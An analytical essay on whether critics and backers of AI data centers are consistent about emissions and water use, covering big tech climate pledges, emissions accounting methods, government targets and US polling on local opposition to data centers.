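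A critic can consistently support the power line and oppose the gas-powered data center. Even if building the line and its wind farms caused 350,000 tons of emissions, they would make up for it in a year. The data center's gas turbines would emit more than that every year they ran. This also fully answers the claim that anyone who accepts emissions from building a railway or a solar farm must accept them from a data center.

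A power line avoids no emissions if it carries coal and gas power to new data centers. Bolthouse is therefore consistent in supporting lines that help replace fossil fuels and opposing lines that deliver power from them. She could still be mistaken about the facts. Her claim that these lines take money from renewables assumes that a utility has a fixed amount to invest, but utilities can often raise more and recover it from customers. A line can also carry wind power later, if wind farms replace the coal plants that supply it.

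Data centers with additional clean power are the hardest for critics to oppose. If the owner pays for wind and solar farms that nobody else would have built, and they cover the data center's electricity use hour by hour on the same grid, the objection to its operating emissions disappears. A critic who still opposes it needs another reason, such as noise, water or the effects of AI itself. The *Sanford Journal* adds a practical argument for accepting such projects, suggesting that clean-energy advocates think twice before demonizing companies that are huge new customers for power while the Trump administration is attacking wind and solar.

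*Common Dreams* answers even this case by arguing that fossil fuel use has to fall, not just stop rising. If a shortage of equipment or grid connections limits how many wind farms anyone can build, a wind farm that serves a data center can't also replace a gas plant. The data center then keeps emissions 350,000 tons a year higher than they could have been, even though it runs entirely on wind.

That reply is sound where clean power is scarce, but it applies to every new use of electricity. A new housing development or an electric steel mill would also take wind power that could have replaced gas. The steel mill may make up for this by replacing a coal-fired one, but new homes often replace nothing. A critic who would give the wind power to the homes but not to the data center has to argue that people need homes more than they need AI. That argument is reasonable, but it no longer rests on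 emissions alone.

Operating emissions alone therefore can't justify a permanent ban on all data centers, because the ban would also stop those that add none. A temporary moratorium is easier to defend, because it gives regulators time to write rules that distinguish contracts that add clean power from those that don't, if they have no such rules yet. Groups that want a pause for this reason should say which rules would end it.

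The public computing center would emit as much as a private data center powered by the same turbines, so anyone who opposes private centers because of their emissions has to oppose the public one too. Critics who object that residents pay while shareholders profit can support the public center if the public really does benefit. The AI Now Institute doubts that it would, because it expects public spending on AI infrastructure to entrench the large companies.

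### The water-wasting machine

The philosopher Kenneth Boyd defends the critics without relying on these differences in emissions. In *AI and the Water Wasting Machine*, Boyd (2026) imagines the Water Waster 3000, which uses drinking water to spin a wheel. The wheel isn't connected to anything, though some people enjoy watching it. Boyd lets readers choose whether it uses one, a hundred or a thousand gallons a day, and expects them to call it a waste in every case. Pointing out that other entertainment uses more water would not change that judgment.

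Boyd argues that even a relatively small use of water can be objectionable if it achieves too little. People who buy T-shirts can still complain about the machine, because clothing is worth the water used to make it. They can complain about AI for the same reason if it produces too little of value.

Boyd acknowledges that golf is a problem for this argument. Golf meets no practical need either, so a society that waters golf courses seems to have no grounds for refusing water to chatbots. He answers that this would only affect a critic's right to complain, and that AI could be a waste of water even if golf is too. He also thinks it is too strict to require that critics do no environmental harm themselves. A person who has just bought new jeans can still object to someone who leaves a tap running. Almost everything people buy harms the environment, so if that disqualified them as critics, nobody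 could criticize ordinary waste.

Boyd's machine is persuasive mainly because he stipulates that it does almost nothing, but the amount of water lost matters more than he allows. A decorative fountain also moves water for people to look at. Few people would object to one that lost a gallon a day, but many would object if it lost a thousand. Comparisons with other activities help people decide how much water loss justifies a serious objection.

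Boyd suggests that the real question is AI's "value-per-milliliter", but says disputes over the amount of water make it practically impossible to calculate. But at Masley's figure of 2 milliliters per chat prompt and the average commercial price of $5.56 per thousand gallons, the water costs about 0.0003 cents. In a drought, water can be worth far more than its price, but even at a thousand times the price it would come to 0.3 cents, so an answer worth one cent to the user would justify its water. It is harder to decide what AI is worth to everyone else, including people who may lose work because of it.

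Boyd also makes it too easy to escape the charge. He says the accusation of hypocrisy assumes AI is worth the water it uses, and that critics keep their moral ground if they reject that assumption "or even just call it into question". By that rule, an opponent of wind farms could escape the same charge by doubting that wind power is worth the land. Fritz and Miller are stricter and require a justifiable reason for treating two cases differently. A critic of AI should be able to say why AI is less valuable than the things they accept, and what evidence would change their mind.

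### Rejecting AI's value

Taft believes this judgment about value already drives the protests. In her view, people who ignore the water in a burger are angry about AI because "they are rejecting the entire premise that AI is worth the price". She quotes the data center researcher Koomey, who says the dispute is ultimately about the value of the service.

She also gives reasons for treating AI differently from golf. "People who run golf courses aren't dining with the Trump administration," she writes, or winning policy favors to reshape society. She adds that golf isn't keeping coal plants open or threatening to put most people out of work. These differences in power, growth and social effects are relevant, and most of them would remain even if data centers used no water.

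Boyd thinks Taft is a little unfair to the critics. Someone who buys a burger may have thought about its environmental harm, and may even believe the burger isn't worth it. By Fritz and Miller's definition, that person isn't a hypocrite if they blame themselves for the burger as readily as they blame others for AI.

Taft's interpretation of the critics' motives is plausible, but she offers no survey to support it. Clements reached a similar view after months of interviews with local officials, developers and activists. She calls data centers "the big box manifestations of our country's collective angst over artificial intelligence". Meyer says complaints about water, energy, carbon and noise hide a deeper unease. Both are describing impressions, and Clements warns that her own relatives would laugh at her phrase and simply say that big tech is coming into the neighborhood.

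The popularity of AI also complicates Taft's claim. Meyer points out that people choose to use it for work and homework, so many of them must value it. Some may want AI but not a data center near their home. Others may find AI useful and still think society would be better off with less of it, just as a commuter can drive to work and vote for fewer cars. Only the second group rejects AI's value in the sense Taft means.

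### Whether the footprint figures still matter

If the dispute is really about AI's value, the critics' opponents can argue that each side reached its conclusion regardless of the environmental figures. On this view, whether a data center uses one million gallons of water or ten million, people who think AI is worthless will oppose it and people who think AI will cure cancer will accept it.

This objection holds for people with extreme views but not for those in between. If a ton of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage, the 560,000 tons from the gas-powered data center do $112 million of damage a year, while the data center with additional clean power does almost none. The table shows what three people should conclude if each considers only this damage and their own estimate of what the computing is worth.

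| Yearly value of the computing to society | With gas turbines | With additional clean power |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | Build | Build |
| $50 million | Don't build | Build |
| Minus $50 million, because its harms exceed its benefits | Don't build | Don't build |

The footprint changes the decision only for the person in the middle row. The person in the first row should still prefer clean power, because it avoids $112 million of damage. For the person in the last row, the emissions make the project worse, but it would be unacceptable even without them.

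Critics in the last row would be more candid if they argued about AI's effects on work, education or the concentration of power. They have a practical reason not to, since local permit hearings usually deal with land, noise, traffic and water, and a council may have no authority to refuse a building because of what its computers are used for. But a campaign based on water use is easy to answer. Clements says that closed-loop cooling can greatly reduce a data center's on-site water use, and that better lighting can keep glare out of nearby homes. A developer who makes those changes has met the stated objections, and opponents who still want to stop the project will have to give other reasons.

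## Climate pledges and data center expansion

Between 2019 and 2021, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta promised to cut their net emissions to zero or lower. All four now emit far more than they did then, and they link the rise to data centers. Critics see this as proof that the promises were empty. But some of the increase comes from a change in accounting, and none of the deadlines has passed, so each pledge has to be judged separately.

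### The pledges and the latest reports

The Microsoft figures in the table come from Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026), and the Amazon figures mainly from Amazon's sustainability report for 2025. ESG Dive summarizes Google's report, and *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026) summarizes Meta's. All the totals are market-based, so they give the companies credit for clean-energy contracts.

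| Company | Pledge | Latest emissions | Change in a year | Longer change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Halve emissions from 2019 and reach net zero by 2030 | 14.5 million tons | Up 18 percent | Up 81 percent since 2019 |
| Microsoft | Remove more carbon than it emits by 2030 | 20.3 million tons | Up 25 percent | Up 58 percent since 2020 |
| Amazon | Net zero by 2040 | 80.9 million tons | Up 16 percent | Up 58 percent since 2019 |
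| Meta | Net zero in 2030 | 11.9 million tons | Up 45 percent | Supply chain up 105 percent since 2021 |

Amazon's total includes its warehouses and delivery network, so it reflects AI less closely than the other companies' totals do. Microsoft's figures cover the year to June 2025 and therefore exclude half a year of construction that the other three companies' figures include.

Google has the most precise target, which is to halve its counted emissions from 2019 levels by 2030. That means going from about 8 million tons to 4 million. Its counted emissions have instead reached 14.5 million tons, after rising 18 percent in the latest year. Meeting the target would now take a 72 percent cut in five years, or about 23 percent every year.

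Some news outlets give different figures for the rise in Google's emissions. The Next Web's *Microsoft promised to be carbon negative. Its emissions just jumped 25%* says that Google's emissions climbed about 25 percent, but that is the increase in its supply chain emissions, which make up 80 percent of the total Google counts. Holmberg (2026), in *Google, Amazon emissions rise sharply, driven by AI boom*, reports a rise of 16 percent for Google and 18 percent for Amazon, which reverses the two companies' figures.

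Holmberg also puts Google's total at 18.8 million tons, which is correct for the full Alphabet inventory that Ernst & Young reviewed. To get the 14.5 million tons it measures against its targets, Google leaves out some food and other purchases that it considers peripheral to its business, and subtracts certificates for clean electricity at suppliers and for cleaner aviation fuel.

Google prefers to cite its operational emissions, which come from its own fuel and the electricity it buys. They fell 2 percent in 2025 while its electricity use rose 37 percent. Kate Brandt, Google's chief sustainability officer, says this proves that the company can grow without enlarging its carbon footprint (Brandt (2026), in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*). The drop proves this only for operational emissions, which are a fifth of the counted footprint. The other four fifths, mainly from making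 servers and constructing data centers, grew by a quarter.

### Microsoft's electricity, counted two ways

Microsoft's 25 percent increase partly results from its decision to stop using a weak form of clean-energy purchase. A renewable energy certificate records that a plant has generated one megawatt-hour (1,000 kWh) of renewable electricity. A company can buy the certificate without the electricity and count a megawatt-hour of its own use as renewable. If the certificate comes from a wind farm that would have run anyway, the purchase lowers the company's reported emissions but adds no clean power to the grid.

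In February 2025, Microsoft stopped using certificates of this kind bought under short-term deals. The effect on its market-based emissions was enormous:

| Year to June | Electricity used | Emissions, location-based | Emissions, market-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.8 TWh | 4.3 million tons | 0.46 million tons |
| 2024 | 29.8 TWh | 10.0 million tons | 0.26 million tons |
| 2025 | 37.0 TWh | 12.0 million tons | 2.71 million tons |

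From 2020 to 2024, Microsoft's emissions from electricity fell 43 percent by the market-based method but rose 130 percent by the location-based method. In 2025, the market-based figure rose tenfold, while the location-based figure rose 21 percent, slightly less than Microsoft's electricity use. The tenfold rise did not reflect a comparable change on the grid. Someone who followed only the market-based figures would have thought that Microsoft had solved the problem by 2024 and then lost control of it.

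The gap is widest in North America. Microsoft's electricity use there caused 6.3 million tons of emissions at grid-average rates, but its market-based figure is 1,232 tons, about what 80 Americans emit in a year. Three quarters of its remaining market-based emissions are in Asia, where clean-energy contracts are harder to get.

The certificates account for much of the increase in Microsoft's total. If market-based emissions from electricity had stayed at their 2024 level, the total would have risen 10 percent instead of 25. With location-based figures for electricity in both years, it would have risen 14 percent, from 25.9 to 29.6 million tons. The 25 percent figure therefore overstates the footprint's growth that year, though earlier totals had made the footprint look too small. Most of the real growth was in the category for servers and buildings, where emissions rose 44 percent.

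S&P Global (2026) reports that Microsoft's emissions rose by more than 26 percent. That matches the company's other set of totals, which follows the GHG Protocol and rises from 16.7 to 21.1 million tons. The lower set includes credits for cleaner transport fuels and for renewable electricity used by Microsoft's customers. S&P Global sees the end of the certificates as a sign that Microsoft is "doubling down" on cutting emissions, because the company says it will put the money into new clean power.

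Microsoft still says it matched 100 percent of its electricity with renewable energy. Its tables show contracts and on-site generation covering 34.5 of the 37.0 TWh it used, or 93 percent. It reaches 100 percent by also counting the renewable share of the ordinary grid mix, which every customer on the grid receives.

Another weakness of annual matching is that surplus solar power at noon can offset coal power at night. Google therefore also pledged to run on carbon-free electricity in every hour by 2030. By that stricter standard it reached about 65 percent in 2025, down from 66 percent in 2024, even though its annual matching was again 100 percent. Webber (2026), in *Big tech was embracing clean energy and turning a corner*, describes proposed accounting rules that would require all companies to match their clean power to their consumption by region and hour. Under those rules, more of the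 companies' market-based figures would resemble Microsoft's figure for 2025.

### Clean-energy contracts and avoided emissions

The companies first respond to their critics by citing their clean-energy contracts. Google signed agreements for more than 12 gigawatts in 2025, bringing its total since 2010 to nearly 35. Meta reports more than 30 gigawatts to date on its *Climate & Energy* page. According to GeekWire, Microsoft has 40 gigawatts under contract in 26 countries, but only 19 gigawatts are running.

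These figures describe what the plants can produce at full output, and wind and solar farms usually produce much less. Google says its 2025 contracts will supply 48 TWh of electricity a year, about as much as Greece uses. That is more than all the energy Google used in 2025. But if its electricity use kept growing 37 percent a year, the total increase would exceed 48 TWh in the third year, and many of the plants may take that long to build.

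Google makes its contracts look even larger when it says that 35 gigawatts could power over 28 million US homes. According to a footnote, this assumes that the plants run at full output every hour of the year. The comparison with Greece implies that they will average about 46 percent of full output, which would power about 13 million homes.

The second reply is that emissions would have been much higher without the companies' efforts. Google estimates that efficiency and clean energy avoided 58 million tons of emissions in 2025 and that its footprint would otherwise have been five times as large. Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) estimates that four measures, among them carbon-free electricity and more efficient Xbox consoles, kept its emissions at 20 million tons instead of 34 million.

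Each estimate compares the company with a hypothetical one that grew just as fast but did nothing to cut emissions. Google's avoided emissions include the results of decisions it had good financial reason to make anyway, such as buying more efficient chips. The hypothetical company might also have built fewer data centers if it had to pay for the fuel and power behind five times the emissions. The estimates are evidence that the measures work, but they don't resolve complaints about the pledges, because the companies promised to reduce their actual emissions.

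A related defense is that emissions have fallen relative to electricity use or revenue. Google's operational emissions per unit of electricity fell about 28 percent in 2025. Amazon's emissions per dollar of revenue are 38 percent lower than in 2019, though they rose in 2025 for the first time, from 109 to 113 grams. Microsoft's emissions per dollar of revenue also rose that year, after falling for four years.

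In November 2026, Amazon set a target using this kind of measure. *Amazon sets goal to cut electricity carbon intensity 65% by 2030* (Hurst, 2026) announced that the company aims to emit 65 percent less carbon per unit of electricity than it did in 2019. The target does not limit total emissions. If Amazon uses more than 2.9 times as much electricity in 2030 as it did in 2019, it can meet the target and still emit more carbon from electricity than it did in 2019.

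The target may also require very little. Joshi (2026) argues in *How Amazon’s new climate target helps its fossil fuel expansion frenzy* that Amazon seems to have met the target five years ago and that it leaves room for a surge of new gas plants. If Joshi is right, Amazon could use dirtier electricity between now and 2030 and still meet the target. That would be hard to reconcile with Amazon's description of it as "science-aligned".

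### Broken promises, missed forecasts and changed priorities

A company breaks a climate promise if it abandons the goal or reaches the deadline without meeting it. Before either happens, rising emissions can mean that the company's forecast was wrong, or that it could do more to meet the goal but now gives priority to something else.

Jay Dietrich, who studies AI and sustainability at the Uptime Institute and used to lead emissions goal-setting at IBM, told Webber that technology companies would have struggled in 2020 to predict today's energy needs. By 2023, he said, they "had a pretty good idea" that those needs would grow quickly. Rich Powell, who heads an association of corporate clean-energy buyers, said many companies set their goals expecting federal tax credits for wind and solar, which Congress has since ended.

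The 2020 forecasts therefore appear to have been honest mistakes. That excuse is weaker for data centers approved after 2023, because the companies then knew roughly how much each one would add to their emissions. If the largest companies can still afford enough renewable energy and offsets to become carbon neutral, as Dietrich thinks, they are choosing to spend the money on other things.

**Google** missed its forecast and has since changed its priorities. Brandt writes that AI infrastructure is growing faster than the grid is getting cleaner, and the company has kept building. She adds that Google always presented its 2030 goals as "moonshots" that might need new technology and policy. Webber suggests that this is a new description of goals Google was once confident of reaching. But eNCA's *Meta says 'reevaluating' 2030 net zero target amid AI buildout* (2026) reports that chief executive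 Sundar Pichai called the clean-electricity goal a moonshot in 2020. Google warned people that the goal was difficult, so missing it would be less of a betrayal than breaking an unconditional promise.

Google could still reach net zero on paper by buying carbon removal credits, which it plans to start counting in 2030. So far it has contracts to remove 1.38 million tons of carbon dioxide and to deal with other powerful greenhouse gases equivalent to another million tons. Even if it halves its 2019 emissions on time, it will have 4 million tons left to cover in 2030 alone.

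**Microsoft** shows the clearest signs of changing its priorities without saying so. The company insists in its report that it is not lowering its ambition, but *Microsoft's emissions surged 25% in 2025 during data center boom* (Day, 2026) reports that executives considered shelving its goal of matching its electricity use with clean power hour by hour. Melanie Nakagawa, the chief sustainability officer, declined to confirm the goal when GeekWire asked about it.

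In June 2026 the company also agreed to take power for 20 years from a 2.67-gigawatt gas plant that it and Chevron plan in West Texas. At full output and 400 grams per kWh, the rate for an efficient gas plant, it would emit 9.4 million tons a year, nearly half of Microsoft's current total. Nakagawa points out that Microsoft has contracts for 4.7 gigawatts of renewable power in Texas. Microsoft can use those wind and solar farms to offset the plant's emissions in its accounts, but the plant would still produce them.

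To become carbon negative, Microsoft would have to remove more carbon than it emits. The removal projects it added in 2025 should deliver 45 million tons over three decades, an average of 1.5 million a year, or 7 percent of its latest emissions. It had signed contracts in earlier years too, but GeekWire cites a report from April that it was pausing new purchases. Nakagawa said the company had not canceled any projects and was examining new ones closely. Microsoft has not broken its pledge yet, but nothing it has published shows how it will become carbon negative.

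**Amazon** has until 2040 to meet its climate pledge, so the most anyone can say now is that its emissions are moving in the wrong direction. Hurst told McDonnell (2026), in *Amazon's rising carbon footprint 'not a one-year story,' CSO says*, that the increase in the company's carbon footprint "was obviously expected" and will continue. Emissions from its purchased electricity rose 34 percent in 2025. She says there isn't enough clean power because permits and grid connections take too long, but she still expects Amazon to meet its goal. A company can let emissions rise for some years without contradicting its pledge if it has a plan to reduce them later. Hurst is relying partly on small nuclear reactors, which McDonnell considers risky on a tight schedule.

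**Meta** is the only one of the four to say openly that it may move its deadline. In its November 2026 report, two executives wrote that they were "re-evaluating" the 2030 date. They said the company had expected steady growth and falling clean-energy costs, and that its plans now require "building the infrastructure that powers AI". Meta's forecast was wrong, but its priorities have also changed. Postponing the goal would break its promise, though it would be more honest than keeping the date and missing it.

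Meta still lists net zero in 2030 as a goal on its website and calls it a "big bet". It also aims for at least two thirds of its suppliers to set science-aligned emissions targets by the end of 2026. If Meta pressed suppliers to commit while reconsidering its own commitment, it would come close to hypocrisy in the strict sense, because it would be holding others to a standard it excuses itself from. Meta could avoid this by giving suppliers the same freedom to change their dates.

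In a letter on the website of the US Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, politicians ask Meta to explain how its actions fit the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C and, if they don't, "why you don't think that matters". This is a fair test for inconsistency because the company can either show that its plans are compatible with the goal or admit that its priorities have changed.

### The claim that AI will cut emissions elsewhere

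Companies also argue that their own emissions matter less than the savings AI makes possible for others. Google gives the most specific figure, saying that nine of its products helped people, cities and businesses avoid 41 million tons of emissions in 2025, about three times its own.

The multiple depends on which version of Google's emissions goes into the comparison:

| Google's 2025 emissions | Total | Avoided emissions as a multiple |
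|---|---|---|
| The total it counts toward its targets | 14.5 million tons | 2.8 |
| Full inventory, market-based | 18.8 million tons | 2.2 |
| Full inventory, location-based | 31.2 million tons | 1.3 |

The estimate of 41 million tons is harder to check than any of these totals, because it depends on what people would have done without the products. Google Maps, for example, suggests routes that use less fuel. Suppose 1,000 drivers accept a suggestion and each emits 1 kg less than on the route the app would otherwise have shown. The apparent saving is one ton. If 600 of them would have taken the better route anyway, the real saving is 0.4 tons. Google also counts savings from solar and wind farms whose developers used Google Earth to plan the layout. The developer, the company that buys the power and the utility may also claim the same saving.

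A more basic objection is that these products are weak evidence about generative AI. The nine include thermostats, traffic-light timing, flight routes that leave fewer heat-trapping vapor trails, and self-driving taxis, but no chatbots or coding agents. Google sold smart thermostats long before the current boom, and a freeze on new data centers would not switch them off. To defend a new data center this way, a company would have to show that the computing inside it will lead to savings that wouldn't happen otherwise.

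Amazon's report calls AI a potential "turning point for sustainability" but gives only examples, such as software that finds leaks and faulty heating systems in 820 of the company's buildings. Such tools save energy, but the report doesn't add up the savings or compare them with the 34 percent increase in emissions from Amazon's electricity.

Global estimates are larger and less certain. They include an IEA scenario with a cut of 1,400 million tons in 2035 and a figure of 5 to 10 percent that Boston Consulting Group gives without explaining it. Josh Parker, sustainability chief at the chipmaker Nvidia, told Webber that AI will eventually reduce electricity use because it is more efficient than traditional computing. AI may be more efficient for particular tasks, but data centers' total electricity use keeps rising.

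The scale of the IEA scenario supports using AI in power grids, factories and transport. Governments and companies could do this and still require clean power for every new data center, so the scenario is a poor reason to excuse data center emissions in general. An estimate that counts only helpful applications also leaves out the extra fuel that oil and gas companies may extract using AI.

### Governments with climate targets

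The United States reversed its climate policy after a change of government, which is different from one person breaking a promise. In 2021, President Joe Biden pledged to cut the country's emissions to about half their 2005 level by 2030. President Trump, who calls climate change a hoax, began withdrawing the country from the Paris climate agreement on the first day of his second term. Webber reports that his administration has canceled permits and grants for wind and solar projects and ordered several coal plants to stay open past their planned closing dates.

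Trump isn't being inconsistent about the climate, because he never accepted the goal, though critics can still call this policy harmful. The country as a whole, however, has changed its priorities. The research firm Rhodium Group found that US fossil fuel emissions rose 2.4 percent in 2025, and AI was one of the causes.

The administration is more open to a charge of inconsistency about electricity. It says the country urgently needs power for AI, yet it obstructs two of the main sources of new power. Trump answers that renewable energy is unreliable and expensive. McDonnell reports that most power company executives consider solar panels with batteries the fastest and cheapest new supply. If they are right, a government that wanted data centers as soon as possible would at least let developers build solar farms to power them.

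Britain fits the critics' charge more closely because it has kept a binding climate target. A 2019 amendment to the Climate Change Act requires net-zero emissions by 2050, and the government must also stay within carbon budgets, which are legal limits on the country's total emissions over each five-year period. In January 2025 the government announced "AI growth zones", where data centers would get faster planning approval and help with grid connections.

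The two policies can coexist. Suppose a new data center adds a million tons of emissions a year, or 5 million over a budget period. The government can still keep its promise if it cuts another 5 million tons from cars, heating or industry. It would be inconsistent to approve the data center and count on staying within the budget without planning those cuts. So far, then, Britain's policy is neither a broken promise nor clearly a change of priorities. To show otherwise, critics would need to compare the emissions from approved sites with the amount the government allowed for data centers in its carbon budget plans.

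This also limits what an estimate for one or two sites can prove. A large figure for a planned data center shows how much the government would have to cut emissions elsewhere to compensate, but not that it will miss a national target. The government also can't dismiss each site as a tiny share of national emissions, because it could say that of every site until the total was large.

In 2019 New York State set a target of cutting its emissions to 40 percent below their 1990 level by 2030, and in 2026 it became the first state to freeze new data centers, The Next Web reports. A freeze stops new data centers from making the target harder to meet, but it doesn't affect existing ones. If developers build in a state with a dirtier grid instead, global emissions could be higher than without the freeze.

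### Households told to save energy

Libertarians make a different complaint about governments and the powerful. Brad Pearce's *Embrace of AI Exposes the Elites' Environmental Blackmail* (Libertarian Institute, 2025) says that officials and power companies have spent decades telling people to save energy and are now rushing to supply data centers. Pearce mentions weak shower heads, costly light bulbs and an air conditioner whose "energy saver" mode seems to turn it on and off at random. He contrasts these with an estimate that OpenAI's planned data centers could use as much electricity in extreme weather as New York City and San Diego combined.

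If an average US household cut its electricity use by 10 percent, it would save about 1,050 kWh a year. A data center that draws 100 megawatts all year uses as much electricity as about 834,000 such households would save. This difference in scale helps explain the resentment. People who put up with a bad shower to help the environment can reasonably ask whether data centers have cancelled out their savings.

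Whether officials are being inconsistent depends on the reason they gave. If they told people not to waste energy, they can consistently support a data center that does useful work with efficient equipment. If they told people that the country had to use less electricity in total, or burn less gas, that reason also counts against a data center with its own gas turbines. An official who defended appliance rules for that reason and now welcomes such a data center has either changed priorities or owes the public an explanation.

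Pearce doesn't identify an official who did both. He blames regulators, power companies, liberals and technology billionaires together although, as he partly admits, many people who promoted energy saving now oppose data centers. His most specific target is Elon Musk, who in Pearce's view made a fortune by promoting a future of lower energy use and now promotes frivolous uses of AI. That criticism doesn't apply to whoever wrote the rules for shower heads.

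He also thinks his power company in Washington state has no good economic reason to promote saving electricity, since the state has plenty of hydropower. The only reason he can find is that the company could sell the surplus to California. That is a good reason, because each kilowatt-hour saved at home can replace gas power elsewhere or delay the cost of a new plant. If a new data center next door uses the saved electricity, the climate benefit is lost, though the household still has a lower bill.

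Pearce concludes that the energy-saving campaigns never had a serious purpose and served only scolds and profit-seeking companies. The data center boom can't prove that. A government may be wrong to give data centers the electricity it asked households to save, but an efficient light bulb still uses less electricity than an old one. People who accept his complaint could just as well ask officials to hold data centers to the same standard as households.

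## Whether supporters and critics face different standards

Supporters of data centers say that the public holds AI to a stricter standard than other construction. Critics say that governments give AI companies tax breaks and leniency that an ordinary factory wouldn't get. Both claims can be true, because voters, lawmakers and regulators judge data centers separately. People may also distrust critics and supporters for different reasons.

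### How data centers compare with other projects

In August 2026 the polling company Public First asked 2,007 American adults about ten kinds of development in their community. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), from the think tank that worked with Public First on the poll, gives the results:

| Project in your community | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
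| New housing | 58% | 15% |
| Road or highway | 48% | 18% |
| Solar farm | 47% | 22% |
| Warehouse | 44% | 23% |
| Wind farm | 43% | 22% |
| Train station | 43% | 25% |
| Shopping mall | 42% | 26% |
| Office complex | 35% | 25% |
| Power plant or electric infrastructure | 35% | 33% |
| Data center | 26% | 46% |

Data centers come last by a wide margin. When Public First asked about nearby land with no other viable use, 49 percent preferred to leave it empty and 33 percent preferred a data center. Far more people would accept a warehouse, which is also a huge, plain building. This difference doesn't prove bias, because someone could apply the same standard to both and still prefer the warehouse, which uses much less electricity and usually employs more people for its size.

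In a Harvard survey from November 2025, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about four large projects in their area. Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) gives the results on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Data centers scored 0.51, below e-commerce warehouses (0.61) and car factories (0.57) but well above petrochemical plants (0.37). Stephen Ansolabehere, the political scientist who designed the survey, concluded that Americans judge data centers the way they judge other big industrial projects.

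In the same month, survey respondents also opposed data centers about as much as one of the most disputed kinds of housing. Healey, of the real estate news site Inman, describes a late 2025 Ipsos survey for the property company Redfin in which 47 percent opposed an AI data center in their neighborhood and 46 percent opposed converting single-family homes into several units. Only 37 percent opposed an apartment complex.

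### Why the polls differ

Polls on local data centers disagree partly because they offer different answer choices. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reports that 71 percent of people in a March 2026 Gallup poll opposed a local data center. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 49 percent were opposed at about the same time. Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed the idea, while Gallup offered only degrees of support and opposition. Among people who took a side, 72 percent were opposed in Gallup's poll and 70 percent in Annenberg's.

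Poll results depend even more on when the poll was taken. In March 2025, 65 percent of voters supported building data centers, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*. A Heatmap poll later that year found 44 percent in favor of a data center nearby and 42 percent against. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026) reports that in Public First's polls for Politico, opposition to a data center within three miles of home rose from 28 percent in January 2026 to 41 percent in July.

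A poll's sponsor could also matter. Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises leading AI labs, polled 6,872 registered voters in May 2026. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* reports that 38 percent supported a data center near their home and 34 percent opposed one.

The last column of the table leaves out everyone who didn't take a side.

| Poll | Date | Support | Oppose | Opposed, of those who took a side |
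|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos for Redfin | November 2025 | 38% | 47% | 55% |
| Public First for Politico | January 2026 | 37% | 28% | 43% |
| Annenberg | February and March 2026 | 21% | 49% | 70% |
| Gallup | March 2026 | 27% | 71% | 72% |
| Milltown Partners | May 2026 | 38% | 34% | 47% |
| Annenberg | June and July 2026 | 14% | 61% | 81% |
| Public First for Politico | July 2026 | 24% | 41% | 63% |
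| Public First for ITIF | August 2026 | 26% | 46% | 64% |

Annenberg and Public First found different levels of opposition, but both found that it rose quickly, so the trend is more reliable than any single percentage. Milltown's result looks low for May. Its clients' interests are a reason to check its methods, which included surveying extra voters in five states with current projects. But the same poll found 49 percent in favor of a moratorium and only 16 percent against, a result AI labs are unlikely to welcome. ITIF's poll is more believable because it shows how unpopular data centers are, even though ITIF's president calls them "essential infrastructure."

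The rise also explains most of the conflict with the Harvard survey. On Harvard's scale, Annenberg's answers from the summer of 2026 would score roughly 0.3 if "somewhat" answers count as 0.25 and 0.75, which is lower than petrochemical plants scored eight months earlier. The age pattern changed too. In the Redfin survey, about half of the youngest adults supported a local data center, compared with 22 percent of baby boomers. By the summer, Annenberg found the most opposition among adults under 30, at 70 percent.

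Gallup's polling allows the most direct comparison with another kind of construction, because Gallup asks about nuclear plants in almost the same words. In the same March survey, 53 percent opposed a local nuclear plant, 18 points fewer than opposed a data center. Opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63 percent since Gallup began asking in 2001.

American opposition to AI data centers is less unusual than some accounts suggest. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) calls it "a uniquely American phenomenon at the moment". But Daily Caller News Foundation's *Americans Really Don’t Want New AI Data Centers, Poll Suggests* reports a Public First poll of 15 countries in which 26 percent of Americans wanted more AI data centers built, compared with about 30 percent of people in Britain, Germany and France. Support was far higher in Nigeria (74 percent) and India (65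 percent).

### What opponents object to

When Gallup asked people in April 2026 to explain their views in their own words, half of the opponents mentioned the resources data centers use, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy. About a fifth worried about local quality of life, a similar share about higher bills and other costs, and 16 percent mentioned pollution. Most of the remaining answers were about AI.

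People may give a practical reason when their main objection is something else. Public First tested this by asking about data centers with different uses, located anywhere in America. For online banking, video streaming and photo storage, 42 percent were in favor and 24 percent against. For training AI models, 31 percent were in favor and 33 percent against. ITIF's summary wrongly describes the 42 percent support as a majority.

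Location made about as much difference. Opponents led by 2 points on data centers for training AI somewhere in the country, but by 20 points on a data center in the respondent's own community. Many people evidently dislike AI, and many also don't want to live next to a data center, whatever it is used for.

Seb Wride, head of research at Public First, says that developers are caught up in "an otherwise intangible argument about how fast to move on AI". Public First also found much more opposition among people who think AI is bad for society. Annenberg's results fit this explanation less well. From spring to summer, opposition to local data centers rose 12 points, while the share expecting AI to harm the country barely changed, from 42 to 39 percent. Heavy AI users were less worried about its effect on the country, but 60 percent of them opposed a local data center, compared with 64 percent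 of people who never used AI.

Fear of AI could still have contributed to the rise if more people came to connect AI with a data center in their town. News coverage of data centers' water and electricity use could have had the same effect without any fear of AI. Public First found that more Americans now believe data centers drain resources than in January, which supports the second explanation, but nobody has separated the two effects.

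In the Harvard survey, support for data centers seemed to depend on more than electricity prices. People who thought a data center would lower prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. That difference fell by about half once Ansolabehere accounted for other beliefs, and expected quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as anything else. But people who already dislike data centers will probably also say that one would make life worse, so that belief may be a result of opposition as much as a cause.

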